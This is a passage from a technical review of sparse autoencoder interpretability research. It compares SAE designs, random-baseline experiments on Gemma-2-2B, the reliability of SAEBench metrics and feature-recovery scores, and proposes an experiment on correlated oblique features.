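| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the more realistic case, with some features much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance and recovered almost exclusively common features. With equally common features, BatchTopK explained about two thirds of the variance and recovered three of the 3,200 features.

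These failures count against the view that the right width and L0 are enough. They were enough in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, but those models mostly used orthogonal features. Here, a typical pair of directions has an absolute cosine of about 0.1, and a feature and its nearest neighbour have a cosine of about 0.35. If an encoder estimates each feature from its inner product with the activation, the 20 features present add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45 to every estimate. Around 40 of the absent features would then look at least as strong as a typical present one, which makes it very hard to find the right code in a single step.

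TopK's near-perfect result shows that this overlap doesn't make the atoms impossible to learn. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because it fixes the number of active latents on every input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. That fits the uniqueness theorems, which assume a similar limit. But the advantage may not carry over to language models, where TopK did no better than the other designs against the random baselines described next.

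For those baselines, they trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values. With BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, the results were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept within 37° of a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed at random directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
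| Encoder fixed at random directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On an automated test of interpretability, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the one whose atoms stayed near their random start scored 0.88. In this test, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, there is practically no chance that any of 73,728 random directions starts within 37° of a given feature.

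Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost orthogonal. The SAE with fixed random atoms therefore has a nearly orthogonal dictionary, even though its atoms have nothing to do with the network's features. Yet a single latent from this SAE classifies concepts almost as well as one from a trained SAE, so a good probing score is weak evidence that a more orthogonal dictionary has found better atoms.

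Shi and colleagues caution that only part of each SAE was random, and the rest could still learn from the data. They also cite a test on GPT-2 small in which researchers tried to control one specific behaviour by editing a few latents. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained ones in that test. At the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, causal editing scores were close to 0.5 for both trained and partly random SAEs, so these scores could hardly have distinguished the two.

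### Which scores can we trust?

Several arguments for orthogonal atoms rely on SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six SAEBench measures by repeating them on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking them during training, and, where possible, comparing them with the ground truth on SynthSAEBench.

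Spurious correlation removal did badly. With the metric's standard settings, an SAE with exactly the right atoms and codes for 4,096 features scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. For two of four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the score also fell as training continued. With 500 latents switched off instead of ten, better SAEs on the synthetic data tended to score lower.

OrtSAE's advantage over BatchTopK on this measure was one of the arguments for its penalty, but it is now weak evidence. The difference on Gemma-2-2B was 0.014, and Chanin estimates that two single runs with the standard settings must differ by about 0.031 for the difference to be meaningful. The gain on Llama-3-8B was larger, at 0.048, but a measure that scores flawed SAEs above a perfect one is hard to interpret even when the difference is bigger than the noise. Matryoshka's even higher scores are hard to interpret for the same reason.

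Chanin left the absorption measure out of the audit because it is meant to detect one particular fault, not to measure overall quality. OrtSAE's lower absorption, which Jin and colleagues confirmed, is therefore still the best evidence that an orthogonality penalty helps. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets, but even it did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

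When the true features are known, researchers can measure directly how well an SAE recovers them, but different measures can give different results. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK came first and Matryoshka last, whereas Matryoshka had come first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests, which did not include plain TopK. Korznikov and colleagues take each true feature, find its cosine with the nearest atom, and average over the features. If the average covers all 16,384 features, an SAE with 4,096 perfect atoms would score only about 0.35, because three quarters of the features would have no atom. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with a different feature and average over the pairs, so the same SAE would score 1. The first score reflects how many features the dictionary covers, and the second reflects how accurate its atoms are.

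Oblique features also make recovery harder to judge, because a single learned direction can resemble several of them. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) warns of this for a test in which every true direction mixes its own random direction with one that all the features share, with weights of √0.3 and √0.7. An atom along the shared direction would have a cosine of roughly 0.84 with every feature, so the 0.8 rule would count them all as recovered by that one atom. Tests for oblique features should match atoms to features one to one and also check when the latents fire.

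A latent can also match the direction of a feature at an obtuse angle to others without firing when that feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* examines a small network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. An SAE with four latents active at a time had a close match for all 22, with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. But two of the matched latents never fired when their feature was present. In a worse SAE, with 13 latents active at a time, the same was true of the latents for three of the 18 matched features.

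In the better SAE, both cases came from pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.9998. The SAE had learned one atom for each pair, and because its codes can't be negative, the latent responded to only one of the two features. Subtracting the atom from an activation would still add the other feature, so the atom can be used to steer with that feature but not to detect it. Detecting both features requires a second atom opposite the first. A penalty on squared cosines, such as the one in *Superposition Without Interference?*, discourages that second atom, but OrtSAE's penalty does not.

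A network trained on a board game is a compromise between synthetic data and language models, because the state of the board gives researchers a list of properties that the network probably represents. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a chess model in which the best SAEs scored 0.48 for how well single latents matched these properties, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. The probes' high score shows that the activations contain this information. The probes also give an estimate of each property's direction, so researchers could compare the angles between those directions with the angles between the atoms. However, a probe's direction, like an encoder's, can differ from the one the network uses to represent the property.

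### Which combinations remain untested

The table shows what the main experiments varied. "Random overlap" means that the directions overlap by chance, without regard to which features occur together.

| Experiment | Correlation between codes | Angles between true directions | Width of dictionary | L0 | Orthogonality rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, word vectors | Unknown | Unknown | 300 | No limit | Required or not |
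| *Feature Hedging*, toy data | Varied | Orthogonal | Varied | Varied through the L1 penalty | None |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, *Sparse but Wrong*, toy data | Varied | Orthogonal, with one test of random overlap | Varied | Varied | None |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, SynthSAEBench | Varied, but weak outside the hierarchy | Random overlap, varied | 4,096 | Varied | None |
| Korznikov and colleagues, random directions | None | Random overlap | Correct | Correct | None |
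| *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* | None | Varied | Correct | Varied, always correct | None |
| *From Flat to Hierarchical*, tree of 20 concepts | Hierarchy | Varied among siblings | Correct | Close to correct | None |
| OrtSAE and C2R, language models | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly fixed | Varied in some tests | Penalty on or off |

None of the experiments has both an orthogonality rule and known true features, so none can show directly whether a penalty moves atoms towards the true features or away from them.

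The experiments that vary the angles also don't test the case that matters most for oblique atoms, in which features that often occur together have similar directions. In SynthSAEBench and *Sparse but Wrong*, any overlap between feature directions is random. In the tree of 20 concepts, the relation is the reverse of what Prieto and colleagues found. Siblings have similar directions but never occur together, and parents are nearly orthogonal to the children they occur with.

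SynthSAEBench could be adapted to fill this gap, since it is designed to let others change any part of the data. Each feature's row in $F$ determines which features it tends to occur with. One could pick 25 fixed directions in the 768-dimensional space, one for each column of $F$, and add to each feature's direction a mixture of these directions weighted by the feature's row. Features that occur together would then point in similar directions, and the size of the added part would control how similar. Using fewer than 25 columns would allow much stronger correlations than the benchmark has now.

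With such data, a researcher could train the same SAE with and without OrtSAE's penalty, first with one latent per feature and the correct L0, then with too few latents or too low an L0. If oblique features are the main danger, the penalty should do more harm as the added part grows, even when width and L0 are correct. If blended atoms are the main danger, the penalty should help most at low L0, where a plain SAE mixes features that occur together. If both are true of the same SAE, the useful result would be the cosine at which the penalty starts to do more harm than good.
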